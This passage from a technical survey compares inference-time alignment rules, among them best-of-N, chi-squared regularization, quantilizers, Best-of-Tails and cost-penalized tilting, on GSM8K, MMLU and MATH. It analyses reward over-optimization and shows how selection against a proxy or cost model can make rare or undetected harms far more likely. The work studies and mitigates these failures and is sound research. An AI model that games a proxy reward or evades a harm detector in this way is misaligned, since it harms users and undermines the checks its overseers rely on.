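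The difference in these comparisons arises partly because the same β selects less strongly under the chi-squared penalty. The difference is smaller at equal M. For evenly spread ranks and M = 10, the mean rank is 0.900 for the tilt, 0.933 for the chi-squared rule and 0.950 for the quantilizer.

The upper bound on the chi-squared rule's regret, again apart from constants, is

√(C · ε²) + C/β + β · ε²

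Choosing β = √C/ε makes all three terms equal and matches the lower bound. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the tilt can miss this rate whatever its β. But the β with the best average regret can still allow a large worst-case factor, which gives only a weak guarantee against a rare harm. With C = 100, ε = 0.01 and R = 1, β is 1,000 and the ceiling on M is 1,001.

### The density ratio as a computing cost

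A lower worst-case factor M limits hidden cost and also saves computation, because a rejection sampler needs M draws on average. At βR = 10, that average is at most 11 draws for the chi-squared rule but up to 22,000 for the tilt.

Huang and colleagues build their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, around this sampler. It draws N responses, sorts them by reward and finds the m at which their ratios average to 1. It then goes through a set of base responses, accepts each with the appropriate probability and returns the first one accepted. Once N is somewhat larger than βR, more draws bring the output distribution closer to the target without strengthening selection, whereas more draws in best-of-N always strengthen it.

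A rejection sampler can also impose a cap on a rule that lacks one. It accepts each output y with probability w(y)/T for some threshold T, or with probability 1 if the ratio w(y) exceeds T. This reduces the largest ratios to T before renormalizing. For example, M is infinite for the tilt of normally distributed rewards with βσ = 2. Truncating at T = 100 removes about 4.8% of the tilted distribution's probability and gives a worst-case factor of about 105. The developer needs to know Z to do this exactly.

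### Results on GSM8K, MMLU and MATH

Huang and colleagues compared the chi-squared rule with best-of-N on grade-school problems from GSM8K, college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, and 512 harder problems from MATH. They generated about 20,000 responses to each question and repeatedly drew subsets from them. The proxies were four reward models with 1.4 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the relative change in accuracy from the base model, Phi-3-Mini, when N = 8,192, so +10% could mean a rise from 50% to 55% correct.

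| Task | Rule | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma (2B) | Llama (3B) | ARMO (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Chi-squared | +0.87% | +5.61% | +12.03% | +12.44% |
| GSM8K | Best-of-N | −5.61% | +4.10% | +12.12% | +13.12% |
| MMLU | Chi-squared | −0.71% | +14.29% | +24.48% | +21.12% |
| MMLU | Best-of-N | −5.61% | +7.57% | +25.41% | +16.20% |
| MATH | Chi-squared | +3.41% | +18.36% | +41.47% | +26.72% |
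| MATH | Best-of-N | +3.32% | +15.36% | +41.74% | +21.72% |

The difference is clearest on GSM8K with OASST, the weakest reward model, where best-of-N lowered accuracy and the chi-squared rule did not. Standard errors on GSM8K are about 1 percentage point, compared with 4 to 6 points on the other two tasks. Huang and colleagues caution that many of the differences are not statistically significant.

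They suspect that the gaps are small because answers are graded only as right or wrong. The ideal comparator then chooses evenly among correct answers, and its largest ratio equals its mean ratio. Their theory predicts that best-of-N does well in this case. The comparison also favors the chi-squared rule, since they tuned its β but fixed N at 8,192. With a well-chosen N, the two methods performed similarly.

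Caution hurts performance when the reward model is good. With Mistral-7B as the base model on GSM8K, the chi-squared rule did between 4% better and 12% worse than best-of-N under the OASST reward model, but 53% to 64% worse under ARMO. On one question examined closely, ARMO's highest-scoring answers were all correct, so best-of-N had no error to exploit. None of these experiments measured a rare harm.

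### Ranking errors and win rates

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) dispute that mean squared error is the right measure, because it depends on the units of the reward. Multiplying the proxy by ten changes its squared error but not the output that best-of-N picks. (It also changes the chi-squared rule at a fixed β, but only by raising the ceiling from 1 + βR to 1 + 10βR.) They also question whether a numerical true reward exists when people only compare pairs of responses.

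They instead measure the proxy's error by how often it disagrees with the true ranking on pairs of base outputs. They measure performance by win rate, the probability that people would prefer the selected output to a base output. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-tuned N is optimal, and the chi-squared rule can be arbitrarily worse than the alternative they propose. This does not contradict the earlier theorems, because the assumptions and goals differ.

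Sriraman and Block agree that best-of-N still over-optimizes when N is too large. Their remedy penalizes only the probability that a rule gives to outputs beyond a chosen multiple T of their base probability. They prove that performance then does not decay as N grows. The penalty is a softened form of the quantilizer's cap. If L is the total excess probability above the multiple T, and no output costs more than c_max, then

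E_s[c] ≤ T · E_p[c] + L · c_max

With L = 0, this is the ordinary bound with M = T.

Win rates are better suited to measuring style and helpfulness than rare harm. An output with a base probability of one in a million appears in about two in a million pairs, so a proxy can rank it wrongly and still have almost no pairwise error, however severe the harm. A win rate based on the proxy's own scores is even less informative. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) notes that, by those scores, best-of-N beats a single base output with probability N/(N + 1), or 99% at N = 100, even while best-of-N's true regret grows. With normally distributed reward errors, the average error of the output that best-of-N selects grows without limit as N increases, whereas the error of a differentially private version levels off.

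### Adapting the rule to each prompt

Hsu and colleagues choose the penalty separately for each prompt. Their method, Best-of-Tails, uses the Tsallis divergence, which is an increasing function of the Rényi divergence of the same order. The order α varies between 1 (KL) and 2 (chi-squared), so the family covers the part of Taylor's range nearest the tilt and does not include the quantilizer.

The method scales rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and draws N responses. It uses roughly the top √N scores to estimate how closely the base distribution's best outputs cluster near the maximum. α moves toward 2 when many outputs come close to the maximum and toward 1 when high rewards are rare, because a cautious rule would then seldom select the best outputs.

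This choice has a drawback for hidden costs, because the tilt's worst-case factor is largest when high rewards are rare. Hsu and colleagues model the gap between an output's reward and the maximum by P(gap ≤ u) = u^(1/κ), where a small κ means that high rewards are rare. At β = 5, the tilt's factor is about 1.2 for κ = 10 but 85 for κ = 0.1. The mean squared ratio for κ = 0.1 is only 1.4, so the tilt looks harmless when judged by average distortion, even though it could make a rare harm among the top outputs 85 times as likely.

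Best-of-Tails also uses a different weight formula from the rule of Huang and colleagues. It gives each response a weight of (1 + (α − 1)βr)^(1/(α−1)), with no adjustable threshold. At α = 2, the strongest possible setting makes the weight proportional to the reward. For evenly spread rewards, this at most doubles any output's probability, whereas the rule of Huang and colleagues, which has a threshold, can increase it by any factor.

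In experiments on GSM8K, MMLU, MATH and a set of human-preference prompts, the true reward from best-of-N and soft best-of-N often rose at first and then fell as N increased toward 1,024. The chi-squared rule stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails generally reached higher true reward than the chi-squared rule, without the later decline seen in best-of-N and soft best-of-N. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the tail estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 samples, that clusters of rewards can distort it, and that their formula for choosing α is a heuristic.

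### When the cost can be measured

All of these bounds treat the cost as something the selection rule cannot see. If a developer has a model that scores harm, the rule can penalize it directly. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, maximize expected reward minus the usual KL penalty, subject to a limit τ on the expected measured cost. The solution is again a tilt, but by the adjusted reward

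r(y) − λ · c(y)

λ is the penalty per unit of cost. Expected cost never rises as λ increases, so bisection can find the right value, using a calibration set of prompts with several base responses to each. If optimizing for reward alone already satisfies the limit, λ is zero.

In the earlier example of a judge that rewards only the one-in-a-million harmful output, tilting with β = 13.8 makes half of all outputs harmful. If a cost model assigns the harmful output a cost of 1, then λ = 0.5 reduces its probability to about 0.1%, and λ = 1 returns it to one in a million. Any limit on the density ratio that achieved this reduction would also restrict the harmless outputs.

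The limit applies to the average over prompts, so cost can exceed τ on some prompts if it is lower on others. It is exact only for the tilted distribution over complete responses. Chittepu and colleagues describe using the tilt in token-by-token decoding as a heuristic, and best-of-N with the adjusted reward only approximates it. They prove that the estimated λ approaches the correct one as the calibration set grows, but the error bound grows exponentially with the reward and cost ranges. With rewards and costs between −1 and 1, λ up to 2 and β = 1, bringing just one term of the bound down to 0.1 would take hundreds of billions of responses per prompt.

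The experimental results are more encouraging. The experiments used reward and cost models trained on human labels and applied best-of-N to two language models with 3 billion parameters. For both, the calibrated λ was close to the value at which the average measured cost met the limit. For the Llama model it was 0.6. At lower values the cost exceeded the limit, and at higher values helpfulness fell. The improved balance between helpfulness and cost also appeared when separate reward and cost models scored responses to 1,024 test prompts. However, GPT-4o-mini gave best-of-N similar harmlessness ratings at λ = 0, 0.6 and 2.

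Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o-mini's tendency to merge helpfulness and harmlessness. Its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the evaluation models. Their explanation is plausible, but the ratings could also be flat because the penalty mainly changes what cost models detect.

Penalizing measured cost can make harms that the cost model misses more common. Suppose a prompt invites harmful answers, and 99.9% of base responses have a measured cost of 1. The cost model gives the other 0.1% a cost of zero because it fails to detect the harm in them. If all the rewards are equal and βλ = 5, the tilt makes these undetected responses 129 times as likely. More generally, if measured costs span a range of K, the penalty raises the upper bound on the worst-case factor from exp(βR) to exp(β(R + λK)).

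A developer can combine the penalty with a rule that has its own cap. Best-of-N applied to r − λc still multiplies the expected value of any unmeasured cost by at most N, and a quantilizer that ranks outputs by r − λc still multiplies it by at most 1/q. With the right λ and the right way of splitting ties, the quantilizer also has the highest expected reward among all rules that satisfy both the 1/q cap and the limit on measured cost.
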